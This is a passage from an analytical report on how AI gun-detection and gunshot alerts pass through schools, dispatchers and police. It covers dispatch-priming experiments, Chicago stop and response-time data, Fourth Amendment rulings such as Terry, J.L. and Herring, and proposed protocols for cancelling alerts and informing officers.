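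That paper reports a second experiment, with 313 officers and a similar encounter. Among officers who had heard the dispatcher mention a gun and had pointed their weapons at the man, 64% mistook a phone for a gun and shot him, according to the public radio station KUNM. This is close to the earlier 62%, but the same researcher ran both experiments.

Two other experiments found no significant effect. One tested a priming message in virtual reality on 77 volunteers at a policing conference, but only about half of them worked in law enforcement, so it could easily have missed an effect. The other, an earlier simulator experiment, compared officers who received a threatening briefing with officers who received a neutral one. A general sense of threat may matter less than a specific claim about what is in someone's hand. Independently repeating Taylor's design with several hundred officers would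 be a better test than either experiment.

### One alert that sounds like two witnesses

Double counting means treating one piece of evidence as two. Suppose a camera alert reaches a principal, who phones the police about a student with a gun. The principal has seen only the software's picture, and would probably have made the same call whether the object was a gun or a bag. The call therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the probability of a gun. Police would be double counting if they treated the principal as a second witness who agrees with the software.

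In the invented example, an alert from the improved detector gives odds of a gun of about 1 to 111. A dispatcher who treats the principal's call as a fresh check, as reliable as the trained reviewer's, multiplies those odds by 19 and gets a probability of about 15%. If the reviewer has already cancelled the alert, the dispatcher should have divided the odds by 19, which gives about 0.05%, so the 15% estimate is roughly 300 times too high.

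The principal might also have examined the picture carefully and disagreed with the reviewer. That real second opinion would raise the probability that the picture showed a gun. But when the two reviewers in the earlier example disagreed about a picture, that probability was still less than 1%.

Each person who passes on the report can add to the mistake. If the principal tells a school resource officer, who then calls a precinct, someone there might count the principal and the officer as independent witnesses and multiply the original odds by 19 twice, once for each. The resulting probability would be about 76%, although the only new information came from the software and the reviewer.

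At Kenwood, the report of a suspicious person didn't mention the software, so the precinct may not have counted the alert twice. But it could have made a simpler and possibly larger mistake by assuming that somebody at the school had seen a weapon, a natural assumption when a police officer reports one on behalf of the principal. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could at least listen to the same emergency call as the software and form their own opinion.

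A second report is valuable when the person making it has seen or heard the event directly. In Durham, police confirmed a far larger share of ShotSpotter's alerts when someone had also called 911. The callers had heard the noise themselves and weren't repeating the alert, although they and the system could still have mistaken the same firecracker for a gunshot.

### Why corrections lag

A dispatcher usually sends the first message before anyone has all the facts. In the Gates case, the dispatcher told officers about the suspects and the suitcases, then told them to stand by while trying to learn more. By the time more information arrives, officers may be driving with their sirens on and already planning around the first message, so the dispatcher has to interrupt them to correct it.

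The software can make it harder to correct a call. In Columbus, staff can change a call's code and priority only until a dispatcher assigns a unit to it. When the call is about a person with a gun, the dispatcher tries to assign a unit immediately, which leaves hardly any time to change the code. After that, a correction has to reach the officers another way, such as by radio.

Hearing the correction may not change how an officer responds. In Cambridge, an officer at the house told the dispatcher that he was with a man who said he lived there, described the man as uncooperative, and added, "keep the cars coming." Asking for more cars may have been sensible, since a burglar could also say he lived there. But the caller had already suggested that the men might be residents, and if officers had known this, they might have found the man's explanation more believable.

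Someone also has to be responsible for passing on the correction. In Oviedo, dispatchers were in touch with the officer inside the school, so they could tell him the rifle might be a band instrument. At Kenwood, the officials who cancelled the alert had no reason to think police were on their way. The procedure that Baltimore County Public Schools describes doesn't specify who should call back officers already on their way because of another report. The police department later promised to remind all school resource officers of its after-hours procedures.

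Fear of blame can lead reviewers to forward doubtful pictures, and it can also make a dispatcher reluctant to recall the police. Letting the officers continue is less likely to get the dispatcher blamed, but it puts the student they are about to meet at risk.

### The officers' side

Officers can't assume that a report of a gun is false. An officer who has heard only "a suspicious person with a weapon" can't judge the report by the base rates for camera alerts, because most such reports presumably come from people. Johnson and colleagues estimate that in about 55% of the police shootings in a Guardian database, dispatch had passed on information about whether the suspect was armed. This suggests that officers often have to rely on such information in the most dangerous encounters, though the estimate doesn't show how often it was wrong.

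Taylor thinks it may be unreasonable to expect officers to ignore what dispatch says about a weapon. He also disputes the idea that they shoot whenever they are in doubt. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release, he points out that officers made far better decisions when the dispatcher's information was correct. Of those who were told about a phone and then saw one, 94% did not shoot, even though the man pulled it out quickly. Telling officers less would remove some false warnings, but also information that prevents mistakes.

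According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, officers at Kenwood gathered around the picture from the alert after searching Taki Allen, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They already knew that he had no gun, which must have made the bag easier to recognize. Still, they might have had the same doubts on the way there if someone had sent them the picture with the cancellation.

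Officers who have only a report of a gun can still choose how to approach. In Taylor's second experiment, lowering the officer's muzzle to about the level of the man's navel cut mistaken shootings from 64% to 30%. Taylor found that officers with the lowered muzzle did not respond significantly more slowly to a real gun. They had heard the same warning as the other officers but had slightly longer to see what the man was holding.

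## Stops, searches and shootings after an alert, and what the law allows

Most gunshot alerts end without police stopping anyone. The Chicago Office of Inspector General could tie a recorded stop to only 1,056 of the 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts it examined, or 2.1%. When officers did stop people, they usually patted someone down and seldom found a gun. US law requires officers to have specific grounds for suspecting the person they stop, but a gunshot alert identifies only a location.

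### Stops after gunshot alerts in Chicago

Officers stopped 1,740 people after those 1,056 alerts, or between three and four people a day. They stopped more than one person after 422 of the alerts, and seven people after at least one alert.

| What officers reported | Alerts | Share of alerts with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pat-down | 825 | 78% |
| At least one search | 342 | 32% |
| At least one arrest | 244 | 23% |
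| At least one gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

If officers recovered one gun after each of the 152 alerts, they found one for about every 11 people they stopped. That rate is probably far higher than random stops would have produced. But most of the people they stopped had no gun, and 468 of the stops followed alerts that police closed under a miscellaneous code, which they use when they find no evidence of a crime.

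The reports include an example of each outcome. In one, officers on their way to an alert saw a car speeding away from the area. They stopped it and found a loaded pistol under the seat of the driver, a convicted felon. In another, officers responding to an alert about a single shot stopped a man who walked out from beside the building. His bulging pockets held an open can of alcohol and a crack pipe, and the officers arrested him for drug possession.

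The 2.1% figure is a minimum because it covers only stops that officers wrote up under the same event number as the alert. It also leaves out any stops they didn't record. Another 1,366 reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had a different event number. The inspector general's staff read 72 of them and found 13 in which the officer named a specific alert as the reason for the stop. At that rate, the 1,366 reports would add about 250 stops, although a sample of 72 gives only a rough estimate.

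### Frequent alerts as grounds for suspicion

In ten of the 72 reports, the officers wrote that being in an area with many ShotSpotter alerts, rather than any particular alert, was one of their reasons for stopping or patting down the person.

In one of these cases, a man crossing the street gave officers the middle finger and shouted obscenities at them. They noticed something heavy in the front pocket of his hoodie and wrote that, because of the many alerts and the gang activity nearby, they believed it might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon. In another, officers approached a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb and patted down a passenger who had adjusted his waistband and whose hands were trembling. He had no weapon either. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. The man arrested had run from officers and thrown a gun onto a roof.

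Officers can reasonably consider an area's history of gunfire, since people there may well be more likely to carry guns, but the number of alerts is a poor measure of that history. Only 12 of Chicago's 22 police districts had sensors, so a street in one of the other ten could have had just as much gunfire and hardly any alerts. Police in several cities could confirm only a small share of alerts, and some of the rest may have been set off by fireworks. An officer who counts every alert as a shooting therefore treats past false alerts as a reason to suspect the next person who walks by.

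### Alerts compared with 911 calls

The inspector general gave no matching figure for 911 calls, so the 2.1% can't show whether alerts lead to more stops than calls about gunfire do. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for Chicago in *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement*. One of their methods, the Knox test, counts pairs of events that are close together in both space and time, such as an alert and a stop made nearby soon afterwards, and checks whether there are more of them than chance would produce.

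Stops and arrests clustered around both alerts and 911 calls. In most comparisons, the effect of alerts relative to calls was the same for people of different races, and the few exceptions followed no clear pattern. Piza and colleagues concluded that gunshot detection may not add to the racial disparities that result from the normal police response to gunfire.

This is good evidence against the idea that officers treat people differently because a machine reported the gunfire. Clustering doesn't prove that the alert caused a stop, because a real shooting could lead to both. The evidence also can't show whether any of the stops were justified, or how many more people police stop in total. Alerts send officers to places where nobody called them, so a neighbourhood with sensors may have more stops overall even if an alert leads to no more stops than a call does.

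Most people in those neighbourhoods are Black or Latino. *Wired* analysed leaked sensor locations and found that these groups made up nearly 70% of the people living in areas with a sensor (cited in VerBruggen, 2025, *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*). VerBruggen mapped the same data for Chicago, New York and Miami and found that sensor locations closely match where gun violence occurs. Police may therefore have chosen these places for a good reason, but false alerts still harm the people who live there.

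Patrol cars' GPS records suggest another way alerts could lead to more police contact with the public. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) reports that officers in Chicago stopped their cars near the reported spot for 74% of alerts, compared with 61% of 911 calls about shots fired. They also stopped about five metres closer. Stopping close to the spot makes it easier for officers to find a casing or a victim, and also to encounter people who happen to be there.

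An officer responding to an alert without a 911 call has little chance of making an arrest. VerBruggen reports that Chicago recorded more than 33,000 alerts from January to September 22, 2024, and about 500 arrests after them. Roughly 400 of those arrests came from the quarter of alerts that came with a 911 call. Arrests therefore followed about 5% of the alerts with a call and 0.4% of those without one. VerBruggen, who is sympathetic to the technology, recommends training officers to understand how seldom they will find evidence, so that they don't act aggressively towards anyone near an alert.

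### Two shootings in Chicago

A little after 2:30 a.m. on March 29, 2021, ShotSpotter and a 911 caller reported gunfire in Chicago's Little Village neighbourhood. Officers arrived within minutes and found 13-year-old Adam Toledo with an older friend. Both ran, and an officer chased Toledo into an alley. Toledo slowed down, threw a gun behind a fence, turned and raised his hands. The officer shot him less than a second after the boy was last holding the gun, and Toledo died at the scene.

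The state's attorney declined to charge the officer, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Adam Toledo shooting*. The city's Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA), which investigates police shootings, finished its inquiry in April 2022 (COPA, 2022). COPA's online case file (2021) contains three ShotSpotter recordings from before the shooting. Since May 2023, it has also included the final report and documents about the police superintendent's disagreement with it. Police officials later sought to discipline the officer for breaking department rules.

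The alert that preceded Toledo's death was correct. Somebody had fired a gun, and the boy had one. The same officers would have responded to an alert from a perfect detector, and the 911 call would have brought police without any detector, perhaps a little later. The case is evidence of how dangerous a fast response to real gunfire can be, and better sensors would not reduce that danger.

In the second case, three officers in a marked car went to a ShotSpotter alert in Auburn Gresham, on the South Side, at about 11:30 p.m. on January 25, 2024. They saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out of the car, there was a loud bang, and the officer fired towards the boy but missed. The bang was a firework, and police found no weapon, according to COPA's preliminary account (2024). WBBM Newsradio's *Oversight agency reveals CPD officer fired weapon at boy who lit firework* reports that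 the boy can be heard on body camera footage trying to explain.

COPA's statement doesn't establish what caused the original alert. If it was an earlier firework, the system and the officer both mistook fireworks for gunfire, minutes apart. An officer who took the second bang as confirmation of the first would have been wrong to treat them as independent evidence, because a noise that the sensors misclassified as gunfire could also sound like gunfire to a person. If the alert was about a real shot, the officer had better reason to be afraid but was still wrong about the boy.

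Either way, the alert had brought an officer who expected gunfire to a child with fireworks. This was foreseeable, because the system is known to confuse fireworks with gunfire. Taylor's experiments on dispatch messages suggest that such an expectation can affect whether an officer fires, although nobody can tell from one case whether this officer would have fired without it.

### The cost to other callers

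Alerts can also delay the police response to people who call 911 about something else. An officer looking for shell casings can't go to a burglary, and Chicago gave every alert the same priority as its most urgent 911 calls.

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that after a district received ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to a call unrelated to gunfire, the officer arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered urgent 911 calls in general, the dispatch delay was 23%.

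That version, by Topper and Ferrazares (2024), explains the method. Chicago switched on ShotSpotter district by district between January 2017 and May 2018. Using calls from 2016 to 2022, they compared the change in response times in each district that received ShotSpotter with the change over the same period in districts without it. This comparison removes the effect of any citywide slowdown that had another cause. Response times in the two groups had followed similar trends before the sensors were installed.

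The delays were about one minute for dispatch, which averaged five minutes, and about two minutes for arrival, which averaged 13. Police dispatches to medical emergencies also took almost a minute longer, and ambulance crews sometimes have to wait for police before they can safely treat a patient.

*A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026), published in City Journal, a magazine that has defended the technology, questions whether alerts could matter so much. It reports that Chicago receives 30,000 to 50,000 top-priority calls a month, but in 2024 had only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month that nobody had also called in. Yet a small amount of extra work can cause long delays when officers are already busy. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to the share of time officers are busy divided by the share they are free. If officers are busy 87%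 of the time instead of 85%, that ratio rises from 5.7 to 6.7, and callers wait 18% longer on average.

Topper and Ferrazares found that, as this explanation predicts, the delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts. They estimate that Chicago's police spent about 75 officer-hours a day on roughly 70 alerts, with three or four officers spending 20 minutes on each.

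The study has some weaknesses. Officers did not record their arrival time for about 45% of calls, so the dispatch figures are more reliable. The city was also opening new data centres for its police districts at nearly the same time, although controlling for them barely changed the results. The results were less robust when the economists left out the ten districts that never received sensors. This is still the best available estimate because it draws on many districts that adopted the system at different times.

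The effect on arrests is small for each call but could be large in total. Only about 3% of urgent calls led to an arrest, so a 9% reduction means one fewer arrest for every 370 calls. At the average of 73 urgent calls per district per day, police in the 12 districts with sensors would make over 800 fewer arrests a year. In 2024, alerts for incidents that nobody had called in led to about 100 arrests in almost nine months. The years and types of crime differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the system may have reduced the total number of arrests in Chicago.

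### What happened when Chicago switched it off

If alerts slow down other responses, switching them off should speed those responses up. *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a map published by the UChicago Justice Project in May 2026, seemed to show this. It reports that after the shutdown in September 2024, police reached urgent calls an average of 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. Mayor Brandon Johnson cited the analysis as proof that the city had made the right decision.

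The 4.2 minutes come from comparing the six months before the shutdown with the six months after it. City Journal objected that this mostly compares a summer with a winter, when Chicago has fewer emergencies. The seasonal difference is probably largest in high-crime areas, which are the ones that had sensors. SoundThinking, the vendor, made the same objection in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* and supported it with the map's monthly data. Areas with sensors were up to 1.8 minutes slower than the others in the summer of 2024 and up to 2.5 minutes faster the next winter. In the months just after the shutdown, the gap was less than a minute.

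Both critics also noted that response times fell by about two minutes in areas that had never had sensors, so at most half of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. They complained that the analysis leaves out calls about gunshots. Leaving them out is fair for measuring the effect on other callers, but it means the map can't show whether police now reach shootings more slowly.

The map's website has a second comparison that avoids the seasonal problem. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes in the others. The difference of about 1.3 minutes is similar in size and direction to Topper and Ferrazares' result, whereas SoundThinking wrote that a year-on-year comparison would have shown an effect near zero. However, the areas with sensors already had much more crime, and violent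 crime was falling across the country, so those areas may have had more room to improve anyway.

Supporters say these harms must be weighed against the lives saved when police reach victims sooner. SoundThinking cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a separate group, that ShotSpotter probably saved about 85 lives a year in the city. The estimate compares death rates among gunshot victims on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. But there was also a 911 call in all but eight of the 160 cases in 2024 in which officers gave first aid to a gunshot victim after an alert. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from police arriving a minute or two earlier, not from finding victims nobody had reported.

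### What police need before they stop someone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Police don't need any suspicion to drive to the place named in an alert, look around, or ask questions that people are free to ignore. They do need a legal reason to hold someone. The law treats someone as held if a reasonable person in that position wouldn't feel free to leave.

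Police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion, a standard that the Supreme Court set in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). They must be able to state specific facts, not just a hunch, that suggest this person is involved in a crime. To pat someone down, they must also have reason to believe that the person is armed and dangerous. An arrest requires stronger evidence, called probable cause, and a stop can turn into an arrest if officers use enough force or hold someone for long enough.

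Courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion. The threshold is clearly below 50%, so police may lawfully stop people who are probably innocent. But they must consider everything they know, including facts that weaken the suspicion.

Being in a dangerous neighbourhood can help justify a stop, but it isn't enough by itself. The Supreme Court said so in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), where it approved the stop of a man who had also run away as soon as he saw the police. Chicago officers who mention frequent alerts in their reports are trying to meet this standard. They may count the alerts as part of an area's history, but they also need a reason to suspect the particular person.

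The leading case on reports of guns is *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a certain bus stop in Miami with a gun. Officers went there, saw a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt who was doing nothing suspicious, frisked him and found a gun. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was illegal. The caller had described the boy accurately, but anyone who could see him could have done that, and the police knew nothing that made the claim about the gun more likely to be true.

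Florida asked for an exception for guns because they are so dangerous. The court refused, partly because anyone could then have a person searched by making a false call. It left open whether a report of something even more dangerous, such as a bomb, might need less support. It also said its ruling didn't settle what officials may do in places such as airports and schools, where people have less right to privacy.

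Fourteen years later, the court was more willing to trust an unnamed caller. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a 911 caller said that a truck had just run her off the road. Police stopped the truck, and the court upheld the stop by five votes to four because the caller had evidently seen what she described, had reported it at once, and had used a system that can trace calls.

A machine's alert resembles these tips in some ways. A gunshot alert is prompt, and police know which system sent it, but it doesn't identify the shooter. A camera alert points to a particular person, as the caller in *J.L.* did, but it also comes with a picture that police can check. In both cases, knowing that the system sent the alert doesn't establish how often its alerts are right.

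### Rulings on stops after gunfire

ShotSpotter evidence had appeared in 190 US court cases by 2021, according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*. The first federal appeals court ruling on a stop that followed an alert was *United States v. Rickmon* (2020). Before dawn one day in 2018, ShotSpotter and 911 callers reported gunfire on a street in Peoria, Illinois, and one caller mentioned cars leaving. A few minutes later, an officer stopped the only car he saw coming from that street. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had been shot in the leg, and police found a handgun in the car.

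Two of the three judges upheld the stop. They relied on the calls as well as the alerts, on how soon after the gunfire and how close to it the officer found the car, and on the lack of other traffic. They compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would be enough to justify a stop. The third judge, Diane Wood, dissented because, in her view, the officer had reason to suspect a crime on the street but nothing that connected this car to the shots.

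Police had fewer witnesses in *State v. Nimmer* (2022), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, but the man they stopped behaved more suspiciously. Officers in Milwaukee reached the location of an alert within about a minute and found one man there, Avan Nimmer. When he saw them, he walked faster, turned one side of his body away and reached towards that side. The court ruled that this behaviour, together with the time and place, justified the stop. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a similar result in *United States v. Jones* (2021), where officers found a man near the location of an alert very soon after it.

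Other courts have ruled against the police even when the gunfire was certain. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard the shots themselves and arrived in less than a minute. They saw several men walking away, shone flashlights on them and told them to lift their shirts. The full federal appeals court for the region, which includes Maryland, ruled that the police had no particular reason to suspect Billy Curry. The same year, in *United States v. Delaney*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that police had unlawfully stopped a man in a parked car near New Year's gunfire.

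Simple arithmetic shows why these results are less inconsistent than they look. The chance that a particular person fired a shot is the chance that there was a shot, multiplied by the chance that this person fired it if there was one. The figures below are invented, though the 40% chance that an alert is real is within the rough range that fits the evidence from Durham and St. Louis.

| Situation | Chance of a real shot | Chance that this person fired it, if real | Chance that this person fired |
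|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 20 people on the street five minutes later | 40% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Officers hear the shot, ten people nearby | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Alert, one person on an empty street a minute later | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The last person is the most suspicious, even though the alert probably wasn't set off by a real shot. In these examples, time, distance and the number of people nearby matter more than the detector's precision. That may explain why judges could decide such cases without settling how accurate ShotSpotter is. But precision still matters for the last person, because the chance would fall to 7.5% if only 15% of alerts were real. A court that assumes every alert is a gunshot could therefore approve a stop on much weaker evidence than it thinks it has.

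Judges also see an unrepresentative sample of stops. A defendant asks a court to exclude evidence only if police found some, so most of these cases involve a person who had a gun. The people in the Chicago reports whom officers patted down and released would have had to sue to get a ruling.

### Plate readers and the duty to check

Automatic licence-plate readers are cameras that read the plates of passing cars and alert police when a number matches one on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. An officer can check such an alert in seconds by looking at the plate.

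One night in 2009, a license plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a stolen pickup truck. The officers in the car couldn't read the plate in the dark and the camera's picture was blurred, so they radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. A sergeant elsewhere heard the message and ended up behind Green at a red light. He could see her plate but didn't compare it with the number on the radio, because he assumed the first officers had. Several officers then pointed guns at Green, who was 47, and ordered her to kneel while they handcuffed her.

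The police and the city won in the trial court, but in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) a federal appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide. Neither side disputed that an unconfirmed plate alert doesn't by itself justify a stop. The city's practice was to check the plate by eye first. The judges said a jury could find it unreasonable for the sergeant to skip this easy check, and could also find that the guns and handcuffs were excessive or had turned the stop into an arrest without probable cause. San Francisco later paid Green $495,000 to settle.

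A second check helps only if it tests the step that might have gone wrong. In this case, the dispatcher correctly confirmed that the number was on the list, but the confirmation was worthless because the number had been misread.

Police in Aurora, Colorado, made a similar mistake on August 2, 2020. Brittney Gilliam was out with four girls from her family, aged 6 to 17, when officers stopped her SUV because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Her SUV had Colorado plates. The officers drew their guns, made the children lie face down on the pavement, and handcuffed two of them. The city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million in 2024.

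A mismatch between vehicles doesn't always prove an alert wrong, because thieves sometimes put stolen plates on another car. Green's plate had a different number from the stolen one, and Gilliam's came from a different state, so switched plates couldn't explain either alert. Checking the number in Green's case and the state in Gilliam's would have removed almost all of the suspicion.

Vanessa Wilson, Aurora's police chief at the time, said the department trained officers to draw their guns and order everyone to the ground when stopping any car they believed was stolen, and that officers needed more discretion. The training called for the same force at every such stop, so once the officers had accepted the alert's match, seeing a car full of children didn't change what they did.

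### When officers don't know that an alert was cancelled

It is harder for an officer at the scene to check whether an alert has been cancelled than to check a licence plate. The cancellation appears on someone else's screen, and the officer may not know that the report began with an alert.

Police often act on information from colleagues without knowing the details. The Supreme Court allowed this in *United States v. Hensley* (1985), where officers in Kentucky stopped a man because of a notice from a police department in Ohio. But the stop was legal only because the Ohio department had reasonable suspicion. Otherwise, it would have violated the Constitution even though the Kentucky officers had not been careless. They might still have had a defence if the man sued them, since they had relied on the notice in good faith.

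By this reasoning, passing a weak report from one officer to another can't make it stronger. Suppose a school resource officer knows that reviewers have cancelled an alert and has no other reason to suspect the student, but asks a precinct to send a car for "a person with a weapon". The officers who arrive may sincerely believe that they have grounds for a stop, but under *Hensley* they don't.

It is less clear what happens if the officer who passed on the report didn't know about the cancellation either, but somebody else in the department did. Courts developed the rule mainly to let police combine their reasons for suspicion, and they have had less to say about a colleague's reasons for doubt. At Kenwood, one of the three officials who cancelled the alert worked for the police department. The students could argue that the department can't claim to suspect someone whom its own reviewer has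 cleared. The police could answer that this reviewer had no part in sending the officers, and that the report came from a school principal, whom they could identify and had reason to trust, unlike the caller in *J.L.*

The three friends who were with Taki Allen may have a simpler argument. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a warrant to search a bar and its bartender didn't by itself allow police to pat down the customers, because being near a suspect isn't grounds for a search. If the officers had a report of one person with a weapon, they would need some further reason to search the others, whether or not anyone had cancelled the alert. The officers might say that they couldn't tell which boy the report was about, or that a gun can quickly change hands.

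Courts have dealt with a closer equivalent to a cancelled alert, the withdrawn arrest warrant. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police in Alabama arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant from a neighbouring county and found drugs and a gun. Within minutes, a clerk in that neighbouring county discovered that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier, but nobody had updated the computer. The Supreme Court accepted that the arrest was unlawful. It still let prosecutors use the evidence, by five votes to four, because the mistake was isolated carelessness and excluding the evidence would do little to prevent similar mistakes.

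The majority added that the result could be different if the police had been reckless in keeping their records, or if such errors were routine. A department that learns from one incident that its cancellations don't reach officers, and then changes nothing, would find it harder to call the next incident isolated. Its inaction also matters in lawsuits, because a city or county is liable under federal law only when its own policy or custom caused the violation. Cities and counties don't have the immunity that often protects individual officers from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule.

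An officer who learns during the stop that the alert has been cancelled has to let the person go if the alert was the only reason for the stop, because a stop is lawful only while the suspicion lasts. The same is true if the officer looks at the picture and sees a bag of chips. *Green* suggests that officers take a legal risk if they know a report came from a machine, could easily ask whether it still stands, and draw their guns without asking. If nobody told them it came from a machine, they can hardly be blamed for not asking, and responsibility shifts back to the people who passed on the report.

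## Designing the steps between an alert and an armed response

The people who sent armed police to Kenwood didn't know the alert had been cancelled, so nobody considered whether a cancelled alert justified sending them. A better protocol would ensure that whoever decides whether to send armed police knows about any cancellation. It would also set in advance how likely a threat must be before armed officers go, based on the harm they do when there is no threat and the harm of arriving late when there is one.

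### When the odds justify armed police

Let p be the probability of a real threat, F the average harm of a false armed response, and D the average harm of a delayed response to a real threat. Sending armed police at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm when the alert is false. Waiting for more evidence has an expected cost of p × D. Sending them is better when p × D is larger than (1 − p) × F, which can be rearranged as:

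p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ D

So armed police should go if the odds of a real threat exceed the harm from a false armed response (F) divided by the harm from delaying a real one. The reviewer's rule has the same form, but here F includes the harm to the student, which a reviewer afraid of blame may ignore.

Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 10,000 false armed responses kills somebody and that delay leads to a death in one in 50 real cases. If deaths were the only harm, delay in a real case would be 200 times as bad as a false response. Armed police should go if the odds that the threat is real are better than 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%. Counting the fear and handcuffing in the other 9,999 false responses would raise that threshold.

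The table applies the rule to the invented school door, where one entrant in 100,000 has a gun.

| Alert | Odds of a gun | Probability | Send armed police only if a delay is worse than a false response by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reviewed | 1 to 111 | 0.9% | 111 |
| Passed by the reviewer | 1 to 6 | 15% | 6 |
| Cancelled by the reviewer | 1 to 2,111 | 0.05% | 2,111 |

If a delay is judged 200 times as bad as a false armed response, the raw alert justifies sending armed police unless it is cancelled. Sending them after a cancellation would be justified only if a delay were judged more than about 2,100 times as bad. Even if guns were ten times as common at this door, the odds of a gun after a cancellation would be 1 to 211, just short of the 1 to 200 needed to justify an armed response.

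Skipping the review would be a mistake, even though the raw alert passes the test. In the earlier example, sending police to every raw alert leads to 20,000 false armed responses. Reviewing alerts first reduces that to 1,000, but it also delays the response to 171 real guns and wrongly cancels the alerts for another nine. If each wrongly cancelled alert is as bad as 200 false responses, the nine together are as bad as 1,800. The review is still the better choice unless each of the 171 delays is as bad as about 100 false responses, which is half as bad as a wrongly cancelled alert. A delay of a minute or two is unlikely to do that much harm.

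D should be an average over all the real threats a detector finds. Most students who bring a gun to school don't fire it that day, so the average is much lower than the harm from a delay during a shooting. The rule also covers only whether to send officers. Even if a 0.5% chance of a gun justifies sending them to a school, it is a very poor reason to handcuff someone there.

### Cancelling every copy

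A text message stays on a phone after a reviewer cancels the alert. Sending a link to a page that always shows the current status would be safer. After a cancellation, the page could cover the picture with the word "cancelled" and the reviewer's name, so nobody could enlarge the picture and miss the notice. This would take the reviewer no extra time.

The inspector general wants staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The app will help only if a cancelled alert looks clearly different from an active one.

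The software could also print on every picture the time it was taken and a warning to check the alert's status, in case someone takes a screenshot. The school resource officer at Kenwood would then have seen that a picture reported at 7:17 was taken at 7:04.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the Kenwood students, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system. Before sending officers, dispatchers would have to check an alert's status, which would take a few seconds. At Kenwood, someone entering the school's address could have seen that officials had cancelled an alert there 11 minutes earlier.

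But a cancellation applies only to the picture in the alert. If a teacher called about a real gun ten minutes later, a dispatcher might wrongly assume the call was about the same snack bag. To avoid this, the dispatcher should ask whether anyone has seen the gun other than in the alert. If someone has, the cancellation is little evidence against the new report.

### Who can start and recall a response

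A protocol should name one person on duty who can request police after an alert and call them off. That person needs a direct line to dispatch and an incident number, since a dispatcher can't easily recall officers without knowing which call brought them.

A single duty official may also be hard to reach. The Kenwood principal told investigators that she had tried to reach safety staff, and someone who can't get an answer will look for another way to act. The duty official therefore needs a deputy, and both need a time limit for answering. If neither official answers within 60 seconds, for example, the principal could call 911 and say that she has an alert whose status she doesn't know. Anyone who sees a gun directly should call 911 without asking permission.

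The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. In the earlier example, a picture on which the two reviewers disagreed had less than a 1% chance of showing a gun, so it is reasonable to ask for more than one dissenting opinion. Waiting for reviewers to meet would be unreasonable, though, and this step also needs a time limit.

If each alert went to fewer people, fewer could miss a cancellation. In the invented calculation for Baltimore County, 12 extra recipients per alert led to an expected 2.4 mistaken reports in two years. With four extra recipients, the expected number would be 0.8. It would be close to zero if the district sent alerts to other people only after its safety office had validated them.

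Reviewing an alert before warning the principal delays the warning by the length of the review, which at Kenwood was at most two minutes. A district that considers this too long could have the software notify the principal after one minute if nobody has decided. Most principals would then never see most false alerts.

### What to tell the officers

In a case like Kenwood, a dispatcher could say: "Camera software flagged an object at 7:04. School safety staff cancelled the alert at 7:06. The principal has asked for a check, and nobody has reported seeing a gun." The message takes about ten seconds to read over the radio. It tells officers the source of the alert, the result of the review and the reason they are going, none of which the Kenwood officers knew that evening.

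The Lawyers' Committee recommends telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. That alone might not help much, because some officers may trust software more than a nervous caller, and others may ignore AI alerts after a few false alarms. Telling officers whether a person has reviewed the alert is more useful. Dispatchers should leave out the software's score, which is misleading.

Nobody has tested how officers respond to a message that calls an alert "unconfirmed". In Taylor's experiments, officers were much less likely to shoot a man holding a phone if they had received a report that he had one. But "unconfirmed" is vaguer than a report of a specific object, and officers may have learned to ignore it. Researchers could test this in the same simulator by giving some officers a report of a gun, some a report with its source, and some a report followed by a cancellation. They should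 also measure whether a reassuring message slows officers down when the gun is real.

### Checks before armed officers

A graded response starts with the least harmful way to resolve the doubt. Staff might look at live video, then phone a coach standing near the student. The table shows one possible arrangement for a school.

| What people know | What happens next | Effect on a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
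| Software has flagged a picture | Reviewers check the picture and live video | A delay of up to about two minutes |
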